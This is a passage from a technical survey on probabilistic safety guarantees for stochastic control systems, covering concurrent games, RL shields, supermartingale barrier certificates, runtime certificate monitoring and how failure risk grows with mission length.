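De Alfaro and colleagues also describe a game called *hide-or-run*, in which certainty and near-certainty differ. A runner hides behind a hill from a thrower with a single snowball. In each round, the runner hides or runs for home, and at the same moment the thrower throws or waits. If the runner runs while the thrower waits, the runner gets home. If the runner runs as the thrower throws, the snowball hits and the runner loses. If the thrower throws while the runner is hiding, the runner can then go home safely. Otherwise they play another round.

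Suppose the runner runs with probability p in each round. The snowball hits only if the runner runs in the same round that the thrower throws, so the runner loses with probability at most p. If the thrower never throws, the runner eventually runs and gets home. With p = 0.01, the runner gets home with probability at least 99%, but this takes 100 rounds on average against a thrower who never throws. As with the two robots at the guarded door in the first section, a smaller p makes success more likely but slower.

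No policy gets the runner home with probability one against every thrower. If the policy never runs with positive probability while the thrower still has the snowball, the thrower can hold it forever and the runner never gets home. Otherwise, as Chatterjee and Henzinger explain for a version of this game, the thrower can throw in the first round in which the policy runs with positive probability, which gives a positive probability of hitting the runner.

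The gap between almost-sure and limit-sure winning arises because the runner has to get home. A runner who only had to avoid the snowball could hide forever and be surely safe. The gap also requires simultaneous moves. In turn-based games, the two kinds of winning are the same even when a player has to reach a goal.

For the thrower, keeping the runner from getting home is a safety requirement. The thrower can meet it with positive probability against every runner, but only by counting the rounds. A thrower who throws with the same positive probability in every round will eventually throw, so the runner can hide until then and go home. Suppose instead that the thrower throws in round k with probability 1/(k+1)². If the runner hides forever, there is a 50% chance that the thrower never throws and the runner never gets home. Any other runner has some chance of being hit.

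That chance can be very small, though. A runner who hides for 99 rounds and then runs has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit. The highest probability that the thrower can guarantee against all runners is zero. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* (2008) notes that a player doesn't need memory to guarantee the highest possible probability of safety. It also notes that earlier practical algorithms gave only upper bounds on this probability, so stopping them early could make a system look safer than it was.

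### Partial observation

If the controller can't observe the state exactly, it can keep track of every state that is possible given its observations. Almost-sure safety depends only on which transitions are possible, so the controller doesn't need to know how likely each state is. The algorithm can then remove sets of states instead of single states. This takes much more computation, since 20 states form over a million sets.

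Partial observation can also make safety impossible. Suppose a sensor measures how far the vehicle is from the middle of its lane but not on which side. Near a marking, steering left is safe if the vehicle is right of the middle and dangerous if it is left of it. A controller that can't tell which side it is on may have no action that is safe in both cases, even though it could always choose safely if it knew.

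Problems in which the system has to reach a goal are even harder. Brice and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can always decide whether limit-sure success is possible, even for a controller that observes nothing. An algorithm can decide this if the controller's memory has a fixed size, but the problem is NP-complete, so all known algorithms can take impractically long on large examples.

### Infinitely many states

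The proof that almost-sure safety implies sure safety still works if the state space is countably infinite and every possible transition has positive probability. With continuous states, a single run usually has probability zero, so the proof needs the closed safe set and continuous dynamics described in the first section.

However, the removal algorithm may never stop. In the countdown example from the section on unbounded noise, the controller can jump from 0 to any positive number, and the system then counts down to the unsafe state 1. The first round removes 2, the second removes 3, and so on. No finite number of rounds removes 0, because the controller can still jump from there to a number that the algorithm hasn't removed. State 0 isn't safe either, but this becomes clear only after infinitely many rounds.

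The probabilities can also start to matter, even when the graph stays the same. Suppose a system moves one step up or down at random along the whole numbers, and 0 is unsafe. Starting from state 1, it has a 1/3 chance of staying safe forever if it moves up with probability 0.6, but it fails with probability 1 if it moves up with probability 0.4.

Some infinite systems have enough structure for such an algorithm to stop. *Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games* (2023) studies programs that communicate through unbounded queues that can lose messages. In any infinite sequence of such queues, some later queue can turn into an earlier one by losing messages. The paper uses this property to prove that its algorithm for almost-sure reachability always stops.

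### Shields

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards or costs. An untrained program can try dangerous actions, so engineers sometimes add a *shield*, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) computes a shield by solving a safety game on a simplified model of the environment. In the lane example, the shield would allow both actions in zone 0 but only steering back in zone 1.

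A shield works with any learning method. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) explains that a shield protects the system during and after learning. It can't guarantee safety if the system starts in a state that the algorithm removed.

Shields of this kind block every action that might eventually make failure unavoidable, however small the probability. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, note that this can rule out most actions. But these shields never interfere with a policy that is already surely safe.

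Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do the same for a limit on the failure probability. Suppose a coin toss takes the system to one of two states. In each state, the agent can choose a safe action or a bad one that always leads to failure. The failure probability must be at most 50%. A policy that takes the bad action in only one state meets this limit, so a shield that never interferes with acceptable policies has to allow the bad action in both states. But then a policy that takes it in both states fails with probability one. The shield can't prevent this, because on any run it observes the policy's action in only one of the two states.

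Their solution is a shield that allows some acceptable policies and blocks others. It gradually allows more actions as it collects examples of what the agent does, without ever exceeding the limit. The main drawback is that it may need many examples.

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent instead chooses an action and assigns a "safety level" to each possible next state. The shield restricts these choices so that the overall failure probability stays within the limit.

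### Almost-sure limits on cost

Some reinforcement learning methods use "almost surely" for a limit on total cost. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) assigns a safety cost to each step and requires the total to stay within a budget d with probability one. In the lane example, the cost could be 1 for every step outside the lane and 0 otherwise. With d = 0, this is the usual safety requirement. With d = 30, the vehicle could spend three seconds outside its lane and still count as almost surely safe. Under Gaussian noise, it couldn't satisfy even this requirement over an hour, because it would have a tiny but positive probability of being outside on more than 30 steps.

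A limit on the average cost is weaker. If half of all runs cost nothing and the other half cost 60, the average is 30, but half of the runs exceed a budget of 30.

The method adds the remaining budget z to the state. Without discounting, z starts at d and falls by the safety cost at each step. If z becomes negative, the agent receives an infinite penalty. If overspending had positive probability, the expected penalty would be infinite, so a policy with a finite expected cost almost surely stays within the budget. The theorem assumes that an optimal policy with a finite cost exists.

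In practice, Sootla and colleagues replace the infinite penalty with a finite one, which removes the guarantee. If overspending adds a total penalty of 200, a 0.1% chance of it adds 0.2 to the expected cost. A policy that takes this risk will have a lower expected total cost if doing so saves more than 0.2 elsewhere. Larger penalties don't necessarily solve the problem. When Sootla and colleagues raised the penalty per step from 0 to 100 in one experiment, fewer runs had unusually high safety costs. At 10,000 and above, such runs became more common again, which they attribute to numerical problems in training.

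In another experiment, a simulated pendulum had to swing upright with a safety budget of 30. Sootla and colleagues applied their method to three standard learning algorithms, trained each with five random seeds, and tested each resulting policy on 100 runs. They report that all the runs stayed within the budget, while some runs of the methods that limit average cost exceeded it. They describe their policies as safe with probability one, but the tests can't establish this. With a true failure rate of 0.6%, there would still be about a 5% chance of no failures in 500 runs. In a more complicated robot navigation task, a few runs of their method exceeded the budget.

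The method also doesn't prevent the agent from exceeding the budget during training. A shield prevents this, but it requires a model of the possible transitions, which Sootla and colleagues don't assume.

Several papers limit the probability of failure instead. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers limits on accumulated cost as well as the requirement that the state stay in a safe set for the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a finite horizon, partly to handle systems for which no policy is almost surely safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) guarantees safety only with high probability, because its learned model is uncertain and it assumes that measurement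 noise and disturbances are unavoidable.

### Transitions missing from the model

A shield's guarantee holds only if the model includes every transition that can happen. A transition missing from the model may be rare rather than impossible. If engineers build the model from data, they have a 37% chance of missing a transition with probability 1 in 10,000 even after observing the relevant state and action 10,000 times.

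In the lane example, suppose that steering back also fails once in a million times in zones 0 and 1, moving the vehicle one zone outwards. After adding these two transitions to the graph, the algorithm removes zone 1 in the third round and zone 0 in the fourth, so no state allows almost-sure safety. Yet a vehicle that always steers back would stay in its lane for nearly three million years on average.

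*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* accounts for such errors by defining the game so that any state reached after the environment does something the model rules out counts as safe. The shield therefore guarantees safety only as long as the environment behaves as modeled. Adding transitions makes the model more reliable but the shield more cautious, since it then has to block actions that might be harmless in reality.

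Suppose an engineer divides the lane of the running example into a grid of cells and computes the transition probabilities from the original, unbounded Gaussian noise. From every cell, every action has a probability of at least 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ of taking the vehicle out of its lane. The first round of the algorithm therefore removes every cell, however fine the grid is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) likewise observes that the probability of violating safety in the long run is often one.

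If the engineer ignored transitions with a probability below one in a million, the algorithm would classify the whole lane as safe forever. Like truncating the noise, this would change the model but not the real vehicle's risk.

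## Supermartingale certificates that bound the failure probability

When every policy eventually fails, a designer can still try to prove that failure is unlikely over the time that matters. One way to do this without computing the exact failure probability is to find a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the state that is small where the system starts and at least 1 on every unsafe state. A bound on how fast the expected value of B can rise then gives a bound on the failure probability.

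### Ville's inequality

Suppose B is never negative and, from every safe state, its expected next value is at most its current value. Then the probability of ever failing from a starting state x₀ is at most B(x₀).

We can prove this by freezing the system at the first unsafe state it reaches. The expected value of B never rises, so after n steps it is at most B(x₀). B is at least 1 on runs that have failed by then and at least zero on the others, so the probability of failing within n steps is at most B(x₀). This bound holds for every n, so it also holds over unlimited time.

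A *supermartingale* is a random process whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at M₀ ever exceeds a level λ is at most M₀/λ. Markov's inequality gives the same bound, but only for a single moment. The section on unbounded noise applied Ville's inequality, there called Doob's inequality, to the vehicle near a wall.

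The bound depends heavily on the choice of B. In the lane where the noise is proportional to the distance from the middle, x(k+1) = 0.2x(k)ξ(k), with ξ(k) a standard Gaussian variable. Both B = x² and B = x⁶⁶ satisfy the conditions. If the vehicle starts halfway to the marking, x² bounds the failure probability by 25%, while x⁶⁶ bounds it by 0.5⁶⁶, or about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰.

The best possible B gives, for each starting state, the probability of ever failing. This function meets all the conditions, and by Ville's inequality no other valid B is smaller at any state. A certificate can therefore, in principle, give the exact failure probability.

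The same fact shows when this method is useless. By the theorem in the section on unbounded noise, failure is certain from every state if the process is weakly continuous and the safe set is compact with no absorbing subset. Every valid B is then at least 1 everywhere, so it proves only that the failure probability is at most 1. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019) write in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* that no supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise doesn't vanish. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the constant function B = 1 is always a supermartingale. However, no useful one exists.

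### Letting the expected value rise

For a finite horizon, the designer can allow the expected value of B to rise by up to c per step. The failure probability over N steps is then at most

B(x₀) + cN.

To prove this bound, we add c(N − k) to the value of B at step k. This term falls by c at each step, which offsets the largest allowed expected rise in B, so the sum is a nonnegative supermartingale. The sum starts at B(x₀) + cN and is at least 1 if the system fails, so Ville's inequality gives the bound. Researchers call a process with this limited rise a *c-martingale*.

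In the running example, the next position is simply the latest disturbance. The expected next value of x² is therefore 0.04 from every state, and c = 0.04. Starting from the middle, the bound reaches one after 25 steps, or two and a half seconds. Other functions do much better:

| Function B | Largest expected rise per step | Bound for a minute | Bound for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.04 | none | none |
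| x⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 16% | none |
| cosh(25x)/cosh(25) | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.45% | 27% |
| x²⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.32% | 19% |
| 1 outside the lane, 0 inside | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.034% | 2.1% |

The last row uses the true one-step failure probability. The best even powers are x²⁴ and x²⁶, which give the same figure, about nine times the true one.

The bound from x² is so loose because x² rises with every ordinary movement. A vehicle at 0.2 is in no more danger than one at 0, since the policy cancels the deviation on the next step, but x² is larger there. A high power of x stays close to zero until the vehicle is near a marking. But it also grows quickly beyond the marking, which makes the bound looser again. At a position of 1.2, x²⁴ is about 80, although leaving the lane counts as one failure no matter how far out the vehicle goes.

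These bounds originate in Harold Kushner's work on stochastic stability in the 1960s. In 2004, Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas used the form that allows no rise to verify safety over unlimited time. Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake later allowed a constant rise and used exponential functions, similar to the one in the table. Santoyo and colleagues returned to one of Kushner's conditions, in which the allowed rise depends on the current value of B.

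Cosner and colleagues adapted Kushner's discrete-time results to the barrier functions that engineers use in safety filters. Their bound covers the case in which the expected next value of B is at most αB + c, with α no larger than 1 − c. The failure probability is then at most

1 − (1 − B(x₀))(1 − c)ᴺ,

which never exceeds one. With B = x²⁴, this gives 17% for an hour of the running example and 99% for a day. The true probability for a day is 39%.

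*Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (Xue, 2024) derives further versions of the upper bound, along with conditions that give lower bounds on the failure probability. An upper bound can overstate the failure probability by at most the gap between it and a lower bound.

### Tighter bounds

Ville's inequality uses only the expected value of B. *Freedman's inequality* also uses the variance and a limit on how far the process can move in one step. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* applies it to a function h that is negative on unsafe states. Suppose that the expected value of h never falls, that h never drops more than D below its expected next value, and that the variance of its next value is at most s². The probability of failing within N steps is then at most

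(v/(a + v))^(a+v) eᵃ, where a = h(x₀)/D and v = Ns²/D².

This result also relies on Ville's inequality. The proof takes an exponential function of the total unexpected drop in h, corrects it for the variance to make it a supermartingale, and uses the exponent that gives the smallest bound.

The paper compares the two methods over 100 steps, with D = 1 and h at most 10. If the system starts at h = 5, Ville's inequality bounds the failure probability at 50%, whatever the variance. Freedman's inequality bounds it at 0.3% for a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, 10% for 0.2, 31% for 0.3 and 63% for 0.5, so Ville's bound is tighter in the last case.

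Freedman's inequality also works when h has no upper limit, as when h is the distance to an obstacle. The Ville-based bound requires h to have a maximum and gets worse as that maximum grows. If h could reach 100 instead of 10, that bound would be 95%. But Freedman's inequality requires a limit on the drop in h, so it doesn't apply directly to a distance under Gaussian noise.

Teuwen and colleagues use quantiles of the noise instead of supermartingales. They compared the methods on a simulated robot in a corridor one meter wide. A base controller steered the robot towards a wall, and a safety filter kept the guaranteed bound on the failure probability over 20 steps within a chosen tolerance. The table gives the share of 5,000 runs that failed. The exponential method comes from *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, and its column shows the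 highest failure rate among the three settings tried.

| Tolerance | Ville-based filter | Exponential method | Quantile filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| 1% | no solution | 0.24% | 0.46% |
| 0.1% | no solution | 0.02% | 0.02% |

All the methods stayed within the tolerance. A rate closer to it means that the filter interfered less than it otherwise would have.

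The noise in this test had a standard deviation of 3 centimeters. For a 10% tolerance, the quantile filter lets the robot aim as close as 8 centimeters to a wall, because the noise is rare enough to push it farther than that towards the wall. The Ville-based filter uses the square of the distance from the middle, and on the first step it keeps the aiming point within 2 centimeters of the middle. Even if the robot always aimed for the exact middle, this filter's bound on the failure probability would be at least 7%, while the true probability would be less than 10⁻⁶⁰.

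The quantile filter is still somewhat conservative because it divides the allowed risk equally between the two walls, although the base controller pushes the robot towards only one of them. Teuwen and colleagues estimate that this alone makes the bound about twice as high as necessary.

A filter based on expected values also has to account for the noise. In the lane, let h = 1 − x². If the vehicle aims at a point a, the expected next value of h is 1 − a² − 0.04, where the 0.04 comes from the noise. A filter that leaves out this term can allow inputs that violate the condition. Cosner and colleagues correct for it. In simulation, their four-legged robot walked along a narrow path 50 times with each controller. It left the path less often and by smaller distances with the correction than with an ordinary safety filter.

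### Searching for a certificate

For polynomial dynamics, a computer can search for a polynomial B by *sum-of-squares optimization*. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative, so writing each condition in this form proves it for all states. Santoyo and colleagues use this method to look for a B that minimizes B(x₀) plus the allowed rise.

Higher-degree polynomial certificates usually give tighter bounds but need many more coefficients. A general polynomial of degree 24 has 25 coefficients in one variable and 593,775 in six.

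Searching for B and a controller together is harder because their unknown coefficients multiply each other. Santoyo and colleagues alternate, fixing one while they improve the other. Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan, in *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations*, also solve a sequence of easier problems, with no guarantee of convergence.

Ghanbarpour and colleagues let the bound change over time. One of their examples is the diffusion dx = −0.5x dt − 0.2x dW, for which the expected value of x² decays exponentially at a rate of 0.96 per second. If the system starts at 0.5 and is safe while |x| is less than 1, the probability that it is outside the safe set at five seconds is at most 0.2%. The bound on the probability that it leaves at any time during those five seconds is still 25%, because that includes paths that leave early and return.

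Another approach is to train a neural network as B. Since training uses only finitely many states, a separate program has to check the result. The two programs work in a loop:

1. The learner adjusts the network until the certificate conditions hold at a sample of states. It can train a controller at the same time.
2. The verifier divides the safe set into small cells. For each cell, it computes a lower limit on B and an upper limit on the expected next value of B. To get the upper limit, it can divide the possible disturbances into ranges, multiply the probability of each range by the largest value that B could take there, and add the results.
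3. If these limits prove the conditions in every cell, B is a valid certificate. Otherwise the verifier examines the doubtful cells more finely or sends states from them back to the learner, which trains the network again.

A badly trained network can't produce a false guarantee as long as the verifier is correct. But the loop may never finish, and stopping without a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

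Certifying a very small rise can require a fine grid. Suppose that B changes by at most 10 times the distance between two states, and that two nearby states move no further apart in one step under the same disturbance. A verifier that checks points a distance τ apart has to add 10τ to the largest rise it finds, to cover the states in between. To keep this addition to 10⁻⁶ in a lane of width 2, it needs 20 million points. With six coordinates, it would need that number to the sixth power, though it can use larger cells where the conditions hold by a wide margin.

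### Other goals and uncertain models

Certificates can also prove that a system reaches a goal or keeps returning to one. A type of certificate is *complete* for a property if a certificate of that type exists whenever the property holds. Completeness is easy to prove for safety alone, because the failure probability is itself a certificate.

*Complete ω-regular supermartingale certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) proves completeness for a much wider class, the *ω-regular* properties, such as "if the system enters A infinitely often, it also enters B infinitely often". It breaks each property down into reaching certain absorbing regions, staying there, and avoiding failure on the way. For systems with countably many states, a certificate exists whenever the property holds with probability one. When the property holds with lower probability, certificates can prove a bound as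 close to the true probability as desired.

One of their examples is a gambler who bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin, but on a slightly unfavorable one while in debt. With probability one, the gambler eventually stays in debt forever. If the chance of winning while in debt is 45%, a gambler who owes one dollar has an 18% chance of never getting out of debt. A gambler who does get out is certain to fall back into debt later and face the same 18% chance again.

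Completeness guarantees that a certificate exists, but a computer may be unable to find it. The step of the proof that decomposes properties also works for continuous state spaces, but the complete certificates rely on earlier results for countable state spaces.

In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) suggest getting certificates from reinforcement learning. The *value* V of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ for some γ below 1. Suppose the system earns 1 per step in a goal set that it never leaves, and nothing elsewhere. Before the system reaches the goal, V equals γ times the expected value of V at the next step, so V rises on average. The function 1/(1 − γ) − V is therefore nonnegative and falls on average, as a certificate for reaching the goal should.

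Their theorem extends this to ω-regular properties. It assumes that the policy already satisfies the property with probability one and that the expected time to reach the rewarded states is bounded. They tested it on a small grid world, where they could compute the values exactly. A value function learned from experience is only approximate, so it would still need to be checked over all states.

The theorem concerns probability one, but discounted values can also bound the failure probability over a finite horizon. Let failure on step τ carry a penalty of γ^τ, and let V be the expected penalty. One of Xue's bounds states that the probability of failing within N steps is at most V(x₀)/γᴺ. In the running example with γ = 0.99, this gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for 100 steps, compared with a true probability of 5.7 × 10⁻⁵. V alone would understate the risk on long horizons, because it stays at about 5.7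 × 10⁻⁵ even though the vehicle eventually fails with probability one.

In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) deal with models with unknown parameters. They add the parameters to the state as coordinates that never change, so a single certificate covers every allowed value. When the model is polynomial, their algorithm can search for the certificate and a controller.

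In their main example, a system starts between 2 and 3 and has to reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. At each step it moves by

a + p + qZ,

where the action a is between 0 and 0.6, Z is uniform between −0.75 and 0.25, and the parameters p and q lie between −1 and 1. If p is −1, the system moves backwards on average whatever the controller does. The algorithm therefore divides the possible parameter values into a region where some controller succeeds, a region where every controller has at least a 10% chance of never reaching the target, and a remainder that it leaves undecided.

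The controller in the first region can depend on p and q, in which case the guarantee is useful only if the controller has their values when it runs. The lane policy u = −x doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the standard deviation of the noise. With B = x²⁴, the bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ per step covers every standard deviation up to 0.2.

### When an assumption is false

A certificate depends on the assumed noise distribution, and small errors in that distribution can matter a great deal. If the real standard deviation in the running example is 0.22 instead of 0.2, the one-step failure probability is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is already above the bound from x²⁴. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the vehicle has a 90% chance of failing within an hour, although the certificate's bound is 19%.

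Certificates that give looser bounds often need weaker assumptions. The bound from x² requires only that the disturbance have a mean of zero and a variance of at most 0.04 at every step, given the past. It can't be improved without further assumptions, because a disturbance that is usually zero but jumps just past a marking with probability just under 0.04 also meets these conditions. The bound from x²⁴ requires a limit on the mean of w²⁴, which depends almost entirely on rare, large disturbances that are hard to measure. Freedman's inequality requires only limits on the drop and the variance, and *Bounding Stochastic Safety* points out that its guarantee still holds if the distribution changes within those limits.

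The disturbances need not be independent, but the condition on B must hold given everything that has happened so far. If gusts tend to persist, the expected next disturbance after a gust is no longer zero, so a certificate computed for independent noise may be invalid.

Errors in the dynamics have similar effects. If a steering fault makes the vehicle aim for 0.2 instead of the middle, its one-step failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about six times the certified limit.

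The conditions also have to hold in every safe state the system can reach. If they fail in even a small region, the system may return there many times, and the proof gives no limit on the total risk. Testing a neural network at a million random states can miss such a region. Numerical solvers can cause a similar problem because they satisfy conditions only approximately. An error of 10⁻⁵ in the expected rise would be negligible for x² but is about twice the whole allowance for x²⁴.

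### Monitoring a certificate in operation

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that tests whether a certificate's conditions still hold while the real system runs. The conditions limit only the expected value of B, so a single increase in B does not prove that they have failed. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence by placing imaginary bets.

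The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. At each step it chooses a stake between 0 and 1, then computes a score from the change in B. The score is positive if B rose by more than the certificate allows on average, and it is never below −1. The monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 + stake × score. While the certificate's conditions hold, the expected score is at most zero, so the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. If the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality.

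In one example, a robot either moves 0.01 towards its target or slips back 0.01 on each step. The certificate requires an average advance of at least 0.005, which holds if the robot slips on at most a quarter of its steps. A slip scores 0.75 and an advance scores −0.25. A monitor with the best constant stake typically needs about 120 steps to reach a wealth of 20 if the robot starts slipping on 35% of its steps, and about 11,000 if it starts slipping on 26%.

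Giacobbe and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the stake, with 50 runs for each setting. In a model of a heated building that lost 8% of its heating, the conditions failed only in some states. A monitor that gave more weight to past scores from similar states detected the failure in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. Monitors that weighted all past scores equally, or recent ones more heavily, never detected it.

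The monitors often missed weak violations. When a controller lost 5% of its feedback, the conditions failed at every step, but each monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs. With a 20% loss, every monitor raised an alarm in every run. The 16 neural certificates were harder to monitor. Under changed dynamics, the monitor that used similar states raised an alarm in 43% of runs, and the other two in about 11%.

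An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer applies, though the system may still be far from failing. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that it still applies, especially for rare events. For example, a monitor cannot detect the one-in-a-trillion jumps from the section on real disturbances until one happens.

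## How failure probability grows with the horizon

In the running example, the failure probability rises from about 2% over an hour to 39% over a day. Over 30 days, the vehicle has about one chance in 2.8 million of never leaving its lane.

### From a step to a mission

Suppose that from every safe state, the system fails on the next step with probability at most δ. The probability of surviving N steps is the product of the probabilities of surviving each step, given survival of the earlier ones. Each factor is at least 1 − δ, so the system survives all N steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴺ. Mestres and colleagues use this argument to prove the rule from the first section, which keeps the failure probability over N steps at or below ε by limiting δ to 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N). For small ε, this limit is slightly more than ε/N. The disturbances don't have to be independent, as long as the bound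 δ holds whatever happened on earlier steps.

The table applies the rule to the lane with ε = 1%. The margin is the distance from the middle to a marking, measured in standard deviations of the noise. It is 5 in the running example.

| Mission | Failure probability allowed per step | Margin needed | Largest standard deviation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.14 | 0.195 |
| One day | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.70 | 0.175 |
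| 30 days | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.26 | 0.160 |
| One year | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.64 | 0.151 |
| A century | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.29 | 0.137 |

For a 30-day mission, the designer has to widen the lane by a quarter or reduce the noise by a fifth. A century-long mission lasts almost 900,000 times as long as an hour-long one but needs a margin only 42% larger. For finite missions, the required margin grows only like √(2 ln N) because the tail of a Gaussian falls so steeply. Going from six to seven standard deviations divides the failure probability by about 770.

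A designer who knows only the mean and variance of the noise needs a much larger margin. Mestres and colleagues give a condition for this case based on Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any random variable can fall far below its mean. For a single marking, the condition requires a margin of √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations, which grows roughly like √N. The 30-day mission would need a margin of about 51,000 standard deviations.

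Overestimating the failure probability at each step also matters more as the mission gets longer. Teuwen and colleagues warn that a loose bound on each step can make the bound for a long mission useless.

Some controllers instead require that the system be safe at each time step with at least a set probability, as judged from the start of the mission. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) calls this *stage-wise* safety. *Mission-wide* safety is the probability that the system is safe at every step of the mission. A stage-wise requirement of 99% can permit almost certain failure over a long mission. If a system is unsafe with probability 1% at each step, independently of the other steps, half of all runs become unsafe within 69 steps, or about seven seconds at ten steps per second.

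To guarantee mission-wide safety S from stage-wise safety, a designer can add up the risks at all N steps, which requires

s ≥ 1 − (1 − S)/N.

Summing the failure probabilities of the individual steps is often much too strict, because it ignores the connection between failures at different times. For example, suppose a fault on the first step has probability 1% and keeps the vehicle out of its lane for an hour, or 36,000 steps. The mission fails with probability 1%, but the sum counts the same failure at every step and comes to 360.

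### A guarantee renewed at every step

A system can be certain to fail eventually even if, at every step until it fails, its controller guarantees at least a 99.9% chance of staying safe for the next 1,000 steps. The running example meets this guarantee. From every safe state, the vehicle has a 99.94% chance of staying in its lane for the next 100 seconds, but it still eventually fails with probability one.

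If the controller also makes a new plan at every step, the guarantee may not even hold for the first 1,000 steps. In model predictive control, each guarantee covers the current plan, but the controller carries out only that plan's first input. Suppose the vehicle can save time on any step by steering close to a marking, with a 0.1% chance of failing on that step, and otherwise drives with negligible risk. A plan to take this risk now and drive carefully afterwards is 99.9% safe, but the controller can make the same plan again at the next step. If it does so every time, the vehicle's chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

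Wang and Gros avoid this by fixing the end of the mission and tracking the probability of reaching it safely. They can't require this probability to stay above the original target, because an unlucky disturbance may lead to a state from which no plan meets the target. The probability stays constant only on average, with failed runs counted as zero. In a one-hour mission in the running example, the vehicle starts with a 98% chance of finishing safely. After half an hour, 1% of vehicles have failed and each of the others has a 99% chance of finishing, so the average is still 98%.

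Their rule requires each new plan's probability of finishing safely from the current state to be at least γₖ times that of the rest of the old plan, where γₖ is at most 1. The controller can always meet this condition by keeping the old plan. If the first plan is safe with probability S₀, the whole mission is safe with probability at least S₀ multiplied by all the γₖ. If S₀ is 99.5% and the target is 99% for an hour, γₖ can be only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ below 1 on average.

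### Step risks with a finite sum

Failure isn't certain over unlimited time if the step risk shrinks quickly enough. If the failure probability on step k is at most δₖ, the probability of ever failing is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … For example, the allowances

δₖ = 0.01/(k(k + 1))

add up to exactly 1%. But if the system fails on step k with probability δₖ whatever happened before, and the sum is infinite, failure is certain.

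With Gaussian noise, the shrinking allowances above require a growing margin: 2.8 standard deviations on the first step, 6.8 after an hour, 9.1 after a year and 10.0 after a century. No fixed number of standard deviations is enough forever, so in a lane of fixed width the noise has to shrink toward zero.

The disturbance can fade very slowly and still keep the total risk finite. A standard deviation of 0.146 after an hour, 0.110 after a year and 0.100 after a century would be small enough. If the standard deviation at step k is 1/√(2c ln k), the risk at that step falls roughly like 1/kᶜ. The sum of these risks is finite if c is greater than 1, and failure is certain if c is 1 or less. Wind doesn't fade with time, but some real errors fade much faster than this. For example, when a controller estimates a sensor's constant offset by averaging independent readings, the error shrinks like 1/√k.

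*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* gets a finite sum by giving later violations less weight. It also lets the limit on this sum change over time, so that the controller can always find a plan despite unbounded noise. But limiting the discounted sum doesn't limit the probability of ever failing. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the discounted sum in the running example is 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, even though the vehicle is certain to fail eventually.

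### Reaching a safe region and staying there

The risk can also disappear because the system reaches an absorbing set, where it stays with probability one. The probability of staying safe forever is then the probability of reaching that set without failing.

Tkachev and Abate show that this split gives the exact answer when the safe set is compact and the probability of landing in any given part of it varies continuously with the present state. Almost every run that stays safe forever then reaches the largest absorbing subset, so the probability of staying safe forever equals the probability of reaching that subset before failing. The survival bound from the section on unbounded noise applies until a run reaches the subset or fails, so the share of runs that have done neither shrinks geometrically. A calculation over finitely many steps can therefore come as close to the exact answer as desired.

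The continuity assumption fails in the lane example with proportional noise, described in the section on unbounded noise, where the vehicle approaches the absorbing middle of the lane but almost surely never reaches it. Tkachev and Abate handle such cases by aiming for a small region around the absorbing set.

In this lane, we can use the region within 0.1 of the middle. Since x² falls on average, Ville's inequality limits the probability of failure from inside this region to 0.1², or 1%. If the vehicle starts a step outside the region, it has at most a 62% chance of ending that step still in the lane but outside the region. After 20 steps, fewer than one run in 10,000 has neither reached the region nor left the lane. The probability of reaching the region within 20 steps is therefore within about one percentage point of the probability of staying safe forever.

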